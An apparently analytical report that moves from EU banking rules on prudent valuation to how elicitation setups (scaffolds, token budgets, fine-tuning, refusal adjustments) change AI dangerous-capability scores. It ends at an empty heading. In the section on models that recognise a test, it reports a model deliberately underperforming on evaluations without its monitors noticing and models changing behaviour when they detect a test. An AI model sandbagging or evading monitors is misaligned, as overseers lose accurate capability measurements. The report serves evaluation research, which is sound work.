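The main reason for the change was procyclicality, the tendency of a rule to make booms and busts worse. If deductions jump during a crisis, banks lose capital just when they are also making losses. The European Commission wrote, in a document held by the Council of the European Union, that banks might respond by selling assets or cutting back on services such as hedging for clients. Widespread forced sales would lower prices further and raise every bank's AVAs again.

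The EBA also made a technical argument, explaining that the normal 50% discount allows for overlaps between the separate uncertainties that banks add together. When one shock makes them all jump at once, adding them may count much the same problem several times. For example, a shortage of willing buyers could widen the range of quoted prices and also raise the cost of closing a position.

This argument is weaker than it looks because, although overlap may well have increased, the EBA published no estimate of it. The EBA chose 66% because it would reduce the excessive part of the procyclical impact by 20–30%. Given the urgency, it held no public consultation and did no cost-benefit analysis.

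But diversification should reduce the deduction less in a crisis, because it only helps when errors are fairly independent, and a shock that hits every market together makes them less so. By the formula in the previous section, a bank with a hundred equal positions should deduct about 51% of the summed gaps if the correlation between errors is 0.25, and 71% if a crisis raises the correlation to 0.5. A share of 34% would be right only if the correlation were about 0.11. Nobody knows the true correlations, but they seem unlikely to have fallen in the spring of 2020.

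The higher factor also strengthened the incentive against careful accounting. With α at 66%, the careful bank in the EBA's example would have deducted 26.9 and the other bank 17, so the penalty for caution would have risen from 7.5 to 9.9.

In the EBA's defence, it changed only the last step of the calculation. Banks still had to estimate each prudent value with 90% confidence under current market conditions. The EBA also invited supervisors to set backstops and to monitor AVAs before and after the discount, so they could still see the uncertainty growing. Even so, it would have been cleaner to leave the deduction alone and temporarily reduce the capital that banks had to hold, which would have given them the same relief without presenting it as a diversification benefit.

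The EBA now wants a standing version of the same measure. In 2020 it asked for the power to set special rules for exceptional circumstances, and the 2024 revision of the Capital Requirements Regulation required it to draft them. Under its proposals, α would rise from 50% to 66% during serious cross-border financial stress or a major shift in market conditions. For a bank that had lost the discount altogether, α would rise from zero to 33%. Setting the trigger in advance is better than passing an emergency amendment, but the deduction would still become a smaller share of the gap when uncertainty was highest.

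### The 2024 proposals

Several of the proposals bear directly on model risk:

- The EBA would drop Method 2, which would end the choice between formulas and the argument about expected value.
- Banks with weak expert-based methods would have to add a margin of conservatism, an extra amount on top of the AVA.
- Banks would have to notify supervisors of the largest cases.
- The fall-back charge would become milder and simpler to calculate. The EBA used an impact study to test several possible percentages.

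The current rule doesn't specify what happens when a bank's yearly check shows that its expert figures are too low. The margin of conservatism would fill that gap. A supervisor could use it to correct a method that is 20% too lenient without resorting to the fall-back charge.

The fall-back charge would become milder but apply to more positions. The EBA would by default apply it to unlisted shares and to any position for which a bank can't work out a correction from independent prices, because no market data supports the bank's valuation. This could cover some of the contracts that the model risk AVA was written for. A bank with ten reasonable models for a barrier option and no outside price to check them against could build a range of valuations under the current rules, but might have to apply the fall-back charge under the proposal. The EBA seems to have concluded that agreement between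 models is not enough without market evidence.

Other proposals would withdraw the 50% discount from banks that have little diversification benefit left to count. A bank that simplifies its market data has already counted the benefit of exposures that offset each other, so the EBA would set α to zero for the AVAs concerned. If the figures in the swap example are amounts before the discount, the bank now deducts €28,593 with the full curve and €14,845 with the simplified one. Under the proposal, it would deduct €29,690 with the simplified curve, so using that curve would no longer reduce the deduction.

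The EBA would also limit the discount on AVAs for unearned credit spreads, which cover uncertainty about the cost of a client's default and include a model risk component. It could remove the discount for every client once a single client accounts for 10% of the total, or remove it only for the five largest clients. The EBA thinks the 10% test fits the problem better, but warns that this part of a bank's deduction could double when a client's share rises from 9.9% to 10%.

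### What the banks said

The EBA's *Consultation on Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation* (2024) lists fourteen responses, mostly from banking associations. Two came from private equity bodies, Invest Europe and the IPEV Board, presumably because of the plan for unlisted shares.

The banks' main complaint was about workload. In its *GBIC Comments on EBA Consultation Paper (EBA/CP/2024/01) Prudent Valuation Framework*, the German Banking Industry Committee acknowledged that the EBA wanted to reduce differences in practice, but feared that already complex documentation and processes would become more complex.

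Respondents also objected to monthly calculation, which the EBA wanted supervisors to be able to require from individual banks as a remedy for window-dressing. One reply in the EBA's *Response to consultation on Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation* called it "operationally challenging". The respondent accepted that monthly AVAs were possible in theory for trading books, because banks already calculate fair values monthly there. But the core approach needs a vast amount of market data, and banks receive some of the data for illiquid positions less often than monthly. Another respondent said the benefits were unclear.

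Banks prefer rules that cost them less, so some scepticism is warranted, but the point about data is a good one. If a bank gets new trading volumes for an illiquid product only once a quarter, two of its three monthly figures will partly repeat old information. Monthly calculation would work better against window-dressing in positions that banks can quickly sell and buy back, and these usually have less model risk.

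### Where the reform stands

In March 2024 the EBA expected to publish its final proposal in the last quarter of that year at the earliest. As of early December 2026, no final report or adopted amendment seems to have appeared. The standard on extraordinary circumstances was due in July 2026, 24 months after the revised Capital Requirements Regulation entered into force, so it is probably overdue as well. Method 2, the 50% discount and the original fall-back charge are still in force, and the incentive against careful accounting remains.

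*Illiquid assets pricing still needs expert judgement, say banks* (Clancy, 2026), published in June by the trade publication Risk.net, reported that EU regulators wanted more transparency in valuations, although some assets remained hard to price. Banks said they still needed expert judgement to price illiquid assets. This is much the same dispute as in 2024, when the EBA complained that banks relied on judgement too often.

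The EBA wants more transparency, and in 2024 it proposed that banks notify supervisors of the largest cases. But in April 2026 it proposed deleting the template in which banks list their 20 largest model risk AVAs. Notifications could replace part of that information, but if the template is deleted before they begin, supervisors will have to request the information from each bank.

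## How far do capability scores move when the elicitation setup changes?

Changing the setup can move a model's score by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points, depending on the model, the test and what the testers change. Of eleven relevant studies since early 2025, five use only general benchmarks, which test useful skills such as programming or web research, and one concerns how safely models behave. The other five measure the effect on a dangerous capability, and all of them cover skill at cyberattacks. Four of those five come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and partly share data. Only one study measures how much the setup changes biology scores, so an evaluator estimating the likely spread on a biology test has to rely mostly on results from other kinds of test.

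### Prompts and question format

The closest thing to an experiment on prompts alone is about safety behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks for problems such as social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras asked the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised measured safety by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points on sycophancy, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points. Guessing could explain that drop, because a model that knows 60% of the answers will score about 70% if it guesses the rest from four options.

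Scaffolds mattered less on average. Two of the three scaffolds Gringras tried changed measured safety by only 0.8 points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, but format may explain part of that drop, because this scaffold split each question into pieces and dropped the answer options from most of them.

Some of the format effect may come from the scoring, because software read off the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open-ended ones. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the scaffold that split up the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator usually has to report on one model, so a small average effect isn't very reassuring.

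### Starace's scaffold experiment

The most detailed comparison of scaffolds is the one by Starace, from June 2026. It uses GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. Starace took 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, and gave five models three attempts at each question with each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and using tools
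- planner-actor-rater, in which the model takes turns at planning the work, doing it and judging the answer
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Level 2. A software defect spoiled some runs of the Claude models. The scores and the first gap column exclude those runs, and the last column counts them as wrong answers.

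| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap with spoiled runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 6 |

The gap for Opus is 28 points or 14, depending on how the spoiled runs are treated. There were 314 of them across the three Claude models, all with the two more structured scaffolds. Counting them as wrong penalises those scaffolds for a fault unrelated to the model. But leaving them out may inflate the scaffolds' scores, because the defect occurred after the software had trimmed a run's history. That happens in long runs, which probably come from harder questions. The true gap is probably between the two figures.

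The comparison is also complicated because ReAct had a different web tool from the other scaffolds and no text editor. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differ by only one to four points, so most of Opus's gap could come from the tools. The tools can't explain most of Haiku's gap, because Haiku scored 51% with one structured scaffold and 24% with the other. The whole gap still matters to an evaluator, because the tools are part of the elicitation setup.

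Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they write out long reasoning before answering, because its cost was unpredictable. A scaffold that forces a model to plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller with the mode on. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, and the models may have memorised some of them.

No scaffold was best for every model. Switching from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor raised Gemini's score by 11 points and lowered Haiku's by 26. Each scaffold also had a different top scorer, with GPT-5.5 first under ReAct, Opus under planner-actor-rater and Gemini under planner-then-executor. So an evaluator can't assume that the strongest setup for one model will be the strongest for another.

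Starace's logs contain a clue to why the structured scaffolds did better on hard questions. On Level 2, the models made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, compared with 9 and 6 with the two structured scaffolds. When a tool call failed, they still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The rater may catch mistakes, or a written plan may help the model continue after a failed step, but Starace did not test either explanation.

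### Other evidence on scaffolds

Pimpale and colleagues had already found a large gap in a 2025 study that Starace cites. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that has since stopped being useful, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

The best figure for dangerous capabilities is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold for cyber tasks, changing the instructions, the tools and the way the agent organised long jobs. The success rate rose by nearly 10 points. This is less than Starace's largest gaps, but AISI started from its own previous best scaffold, which was already a serious effort. Because AISI changed the prompt and the tools together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

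Some apparent gaps are probably due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's scores differed by up to 26.7 points across the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. But the test used only 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to about four tasks, and it was not statistically significant. Rerunning an identical setup changed the score by 13 points. Starace's Level 2 percentages are much more reliable because they are based on about 258 attempts for each combination of model and scaffold.

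A scaffold can also raise a score by doing the work itself. Zhang and colleagues examined a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also checked only the format of the records, not whether they were correct. When Zhang and colleagues left the work to the models and compared the results with the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a high score under an elaborate scaffold may be weak evidence of what the model itself can do.

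### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

If each change in setup moved all models' scores by the same amount, evaluators could still compare a new model with an older one they already understood. They would need only the ranking, so the absolute scores could be wrong.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses results on a subset of tasks to predict results on the whole benchmark, and covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Predicted rankings stayed close to the real ones, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 across the different kinds of test. Predictions of the absolute score were less accurate. They explained 90% of the variation in the easiest test but only 65% when the agents used a scaffold missing from the earlier data.

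Ndzomga ranked complete agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, and showed that a subset of tasks is enough to put those agents in order. This doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes, and seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds to compare.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. It calculated a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if the measured ranking reflects only lasting differences and 0 if it reflects none. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, but for the underlying models it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Rankings of models are therefore fairly reliable on some benchmarks and very unreliable on others.

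More tasks would not help much. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches a limit:

V / (V + W / n)

Suppose the variance between models is 4, and the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better is 2. With one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 0.67, even with a million tasks. The limit rises to 0.80 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimated that an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on the benchmarks they studied.

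Testing one setup on more tasks doesn't show an evaluator what scores other setups would give, just as running one pricing model more precisely doesn't show a bank what values other pricing models would give.

### Computing budgets

Testers usually measure a computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), based on tests run with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical number of tokens. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

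Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million tokens, a cap AISI had used before, to 50 million is a little over four doublings, so a test capped at the lower figure leaves out four such gains. Each further gain requires as many additional tokens as have already been used. Still, an attempt with 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60. The total cost is high because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each.

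AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is shaky because it seems to go beyond anything the models attempted. AISI lists the longest task in its narrow cyber suite at 12 hours.

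The basic finding is still convincing because it has a simple explanation. The number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, and a one-hour task takes millions, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

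*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond cyber tasks. It measures the average gain for six models on five general benchmarks when the inference budget exceeds the highest that published tests typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
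| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro may be small because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, increasing the budget more than 600-fold had hardly any effect. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. On AISI's short hacking challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

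The test behind these gains was lenient. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and a single correct one was enough on every benchmark except HealthBench, which gives partial credit. In half of the runs on the general benchmarks, the testers also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. How realistic such feedback is depends on the harm, since a hacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks.

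Budgets and scaffolds also interact. AISI found that its improved scaffold needed only about 13% of the older one's tokens to reach a 25% success rate on cyber tasks. At that success rate, switching scaffolds was worth about as much as doubling the budget three times. If the improved scaffold only saves tokens, a large enough budget would give the same score without it, and adding the two gains together would overstate the total. If it lets the model solve tasks that it couldn't otherwise solve at any budget, the gains do add up. AISI's figures don't show which is true.

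### Fine-tuning

The evidence on fine-tuning is the thinnest. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and train further. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out what a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could train it to do (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks.

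The biology scores rose substantially. On one test of long questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score would have been a badly misleading measure of its ability. The retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and the removal of refusals. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

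In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made hardly any difference. After training on 264 hacking challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped, and other elicitation methods added at most four points. In the simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it had hints. This is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because small improvements don't show up on a test that is much too hard for the model.

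According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the "High" capability threshold in either field, even after the extra training.

"Worst case" is too strong a description of this test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple and a longer round of training on scientific texts might have added more. The experiment also covers only one model, but it shows that fine-tuning the same model can have very different effects in two fields, so a developer can't measure the effect in cybersecurity and assume it is the same in biology.

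### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

Better models did not consistently need less help from the scaffold, contrary to what Starace predicted before running the experiment. On Level 1, the gap between scaffolds shrank within the Claude family, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

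The small gap for Opus on Level 1 may only mean that the questions were too easy. Opus already got 83% right with ReAct, so it had at most 17 points to gain. Using the ratio of right to wrong answers reduces this problem. On Level 2, the best scaffold raised that ratio from 1.3 to 5.1 for Opus, but only from 3.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.5. So GPT-5.5 seems less sensitive to these three scaffolds, and its high starting score isn't the whole reason. Nobody knows whether its results would vary as little with other scaffolds.

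On SWE-bench, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic scaffold, according to AISI. That advantage has since narrowed, but the reason is unclear. Newer models may depend less on scaffolds, but AISI notes that the benchmark may also have become too easy, or that scaffold developers may not yet have caught up with the newest models.

Scores increasingly depend on the computing budget, at least in cybersecurity. AISI writes that until about November 2025, extra budget rarely changed results because models got stuck early. Newer models can keep working productively for much longer. AISI found that over the past year, the time horizon of the leading models rose about 60% more steeply with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that kept its budget fixed would have underestimated both its latest model and the speed of progress.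 However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

Tests that have become too easy can completely hide the difference in scores between elicitation setups. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget could hardly raise those scores, although it might make a big difference on harder tasks.

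A developer would therefore have to measure the elicitation gap again for each new model, on tasks hard enough to show it, rather than add the same number of points to every score. An allowance based on the models of early 2025 would have been too small for the cyber models of 2026, because the earlier models gained little from extra compute.

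## How do developers and evaluators report elicitation now?

AI developers publish most of their dangerous-capability results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI now accounts for refusals in its cards by showing how a model might have scored if it had answered every question. It makes no comparable adjustment for untested scaffolds or for budgets larger than the one it used.

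### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes four tests for the "High" capability threshold in biology. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a plain score counts a refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore adds an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a success.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, instead leaves out the refused questions. The fourth column below shows OpenAI's figures recalculated this way. All figures are percentages, and the indicative threshold is the score that OpenAI treats as a warning sign.

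| Test | Plain score | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 31 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 41.4 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 80 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48.4 | 63.5 | 57.0 | 36.4 |

The adjustment matters most on the tacit knowledge test, which covers what people usually learn only by doing the work. Refusals there account for 27 points, equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions, which is enough to move the model across the threshold. With three of the four adjusted scores above their thresholds, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High.

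OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound", but it is conservative only about refusals. A wrong answer still counts as wrong, even if the model could have got it right with better tools or more computing. On the published procedures, the adjusted score is about 9 points below the threshold. McFadyen and colleagues tried larger budgets, which added more than 9 points on some tests and almost nothing on others, so this result doesn't establish whether stronger elicitation would close the gap.

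OpenAI is more careful in its general policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its capability thresholds. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. The 45.4% is therefore an upper bound in the system card and a lower bound under the policy. Both descriptions are defensible because they concern different sources of error, but a reader who sees only "upper bound" will probably think the model can't do any better.

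The adjustment also becomes less useful as models refuse more questions. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI notes that Astra refused much more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in its scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

A better solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. OpenAI did this in its four tests for the "Critical" threshold in biology, which concerns help with designing new biological threats. The tests use safer stand-ins for such designs, such as predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals.

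| Test | Released model | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a gene-therapy virus | 0.528 | No separate score | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

For the human protein, OpenAI cautiously put the better of the two scores in its results table. The version without refusals did slightly worse, which shows why it is worth testing both. But the two versions differ mainly in their refusal training, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence of how much a different scaffold or fine-tuning in biology would change the result.

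According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports Fable's scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Customers want to know how the model performs with those safeguards, but Mythos is the more relevant version for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may find a way around them.

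Anthropic sometimes reports the best result from several computing settings. A correction in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 changed the effort setting at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, from "max" to "high". Anthropic had therefore tried more than one setting, and the highest did not give the best result.

### Best attempt or average attempt

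Evaluators usually let a model try each task several times. They can then report the average success rate of a single attempt, called pass@1, or the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 30% of the time would score 83% with five attempts. The gain is smaller if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others.

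The security company Irregular reported both kinds of figure when it tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long hacking scenarios. According to OpenAI, the model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A reader who saw "90%" in one report and "59%" in another could easily think they described different models. The higher figure is usually the right one for judging the danger from an attacker who can retry with little difficulty, while the average matters more if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

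OpenAI reports results from its own cyber tests in different ways. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it combines the progress a model makes over five attempts. For a reverse-engineering test, it gives both pass@1 and pass@4. On ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges, it plots the success rate against the number of tokens the model wrote. This plot is the most informative of these formats because it shows whether the score was still rising when the token budget ran out.

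A high score needs checking too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because some of the old flaws were probably in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one it recalled.

OpenAI relied on more than benchmarks for its final decision on cybersecurity. Its experts had Astra work on a real browser and a real operating system, using OpenAI's standard coding scaffold, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, which had more protections. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

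### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can test more versions of a model, although they often have little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's November model with different safeguards, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the model's release.

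SecureBio's whole assessment, including the tests of safeguards, took less than three weeks, not much longer than AISI spent on improving a single scaffold. It still found that an early version of the model, with the system's separate safety filters switched off, rarely refused to help with evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time.

METR has also tested models before release, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report among the contents of Anthropic's latest system card. METR is best known for estimating time horizons, usually at a 50% success rate instead of the 80% in AISI's figures. Its August 2025 estimate for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours. METR calculates such intervals by resampling the tasks and the model's attempts at them, so they cover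 luck and the choice of tasks but not what a better scaffold would have achieved. For that reason, METR treats its results as lower bounds, and the true range is wider than the published one, mostly on the high side.

AISI's reports on cyber tasks come closer to showing the range itself, because they give time horizons for the same models at more than one token budget.

### Models that recognise a test

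A model that deliberately underperforms can get a low score even after extensive elicitation. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. It did so when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, so the finding doesn't show that it deliberately underperformed in the biology tests.

The successor model shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and worries that this evaluation awareness may have affected them. A fall this small could also be due to chance or another change in refusals.

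Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its audits of how models behave. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The post criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know that the results may be off but can't correct them.

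### Margins below the threshold

A developer could allow for weak elicitation by acting before a score reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to this, with "alert thresholds" that the company sets below its critical capability levels. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. An alert threshold gives the developer time to prepare, but its value depends on how far below the critical level it is and whether that distance reflects measured elicitation gaps.

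OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly relied on the burden of proof instead, reporting or acting on risks that they cannot rule out. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, about four weeks before the system card confirmed them.

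This approach can be very cautious, and it has the advantage of not requiring anyone to quantify the uncertainty. But it depends on what the company thinks is enough to rule something out. In the biology tests for the Critical threshold, OpenAI compares each score directly with its indicative threshold and concludes from four results below those thresholds that the model is not Critical. It makes no deduction for elicitation, even for the gene-therapy virus, where the score of 0.528 is fairly close to the threshold of 0.600.

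The threshold could already include a margin. OpenAI set three of these four thresholds partly from a survey of 14 experts, and it calls them preliminary. If the experts chose 0.60 because danger begins at 0.80, the margin is generous, but there is no margin if 0.60 was their best guess of where danger begins.

### What the EU asks for

The most detailed official expectations are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

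Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods including more compute, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. For risks of deliberate misuse, testers' elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could achieve. Testers must also give the model scaffolds and tools like those it will have in normal use.

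The chapter also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and this margin must account for possible under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the test. This is very close to the idea behind an adjusted score, but the code doesn't specify the margin's size or how to calculate it. EU banking law was in a similar position before the EBA proposed a percentage.

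The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers already seem to be organising their policies around the code. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on systemic risk analysis, risk tiers, deciding whether a risk is acceptable and model reporting, all terms or tasks from the chapter.

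Signatories send their full model reports to the Commission's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. A developer could therefore have a well-argued margin that no outside researcher can check.

### What the audits found

Academic papers generally disclose less than the best system cards. *Frontier Lag* examined papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The first version, from May 2026, covered 4,766 papers and found a median gap of 10.85 points. The September version covered 12,668 papers and found a median gap of 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet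 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The true gap may well be smaller. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so the audit had to estimate the date. If its estimate was too late, it compared the tested models with models that didn't exist when the tests were run. In the 746 papers that give a date, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the true gap across all papers is probably between 3.52 points and the audit's overall estimate.

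This measures the choice of an outdated or cheaper model rather than a weak setup, so it is also not an elicitation gap in the usual sense. The findings on disclosure are more relevant. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models state whether the testers had switched reasoning on. *Frontier Lag* also cites the 2026 AI Index, in which major developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 over two editions, although that index covers much more than elicitation.

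*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same programming benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which report to cite, because the two had used different scaffolds and one of the scaffolds had since changed.

They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on whether a reader could work out what the testers had run. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five categories: the exact benchmark, the scaffold and its environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The average was 0.38 for the eight papers on agents and 0.66 for the four on simpler tests. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and only two of the twelve papers fully disclosed the settings.

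The audit's scores are rough. One person did all the scoring in a single pass and had to rely on the abstract and code repository for two papers. The original SWE-bench paper got zero for its scaffold although it didn't use an agent; according to the audit, another scorer might have marked this "not applicable". But the costs are clearly missing, and a reader who doesn't know the budget can't tell whether a larger one would have raised the model's score.

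### What a reader can recover

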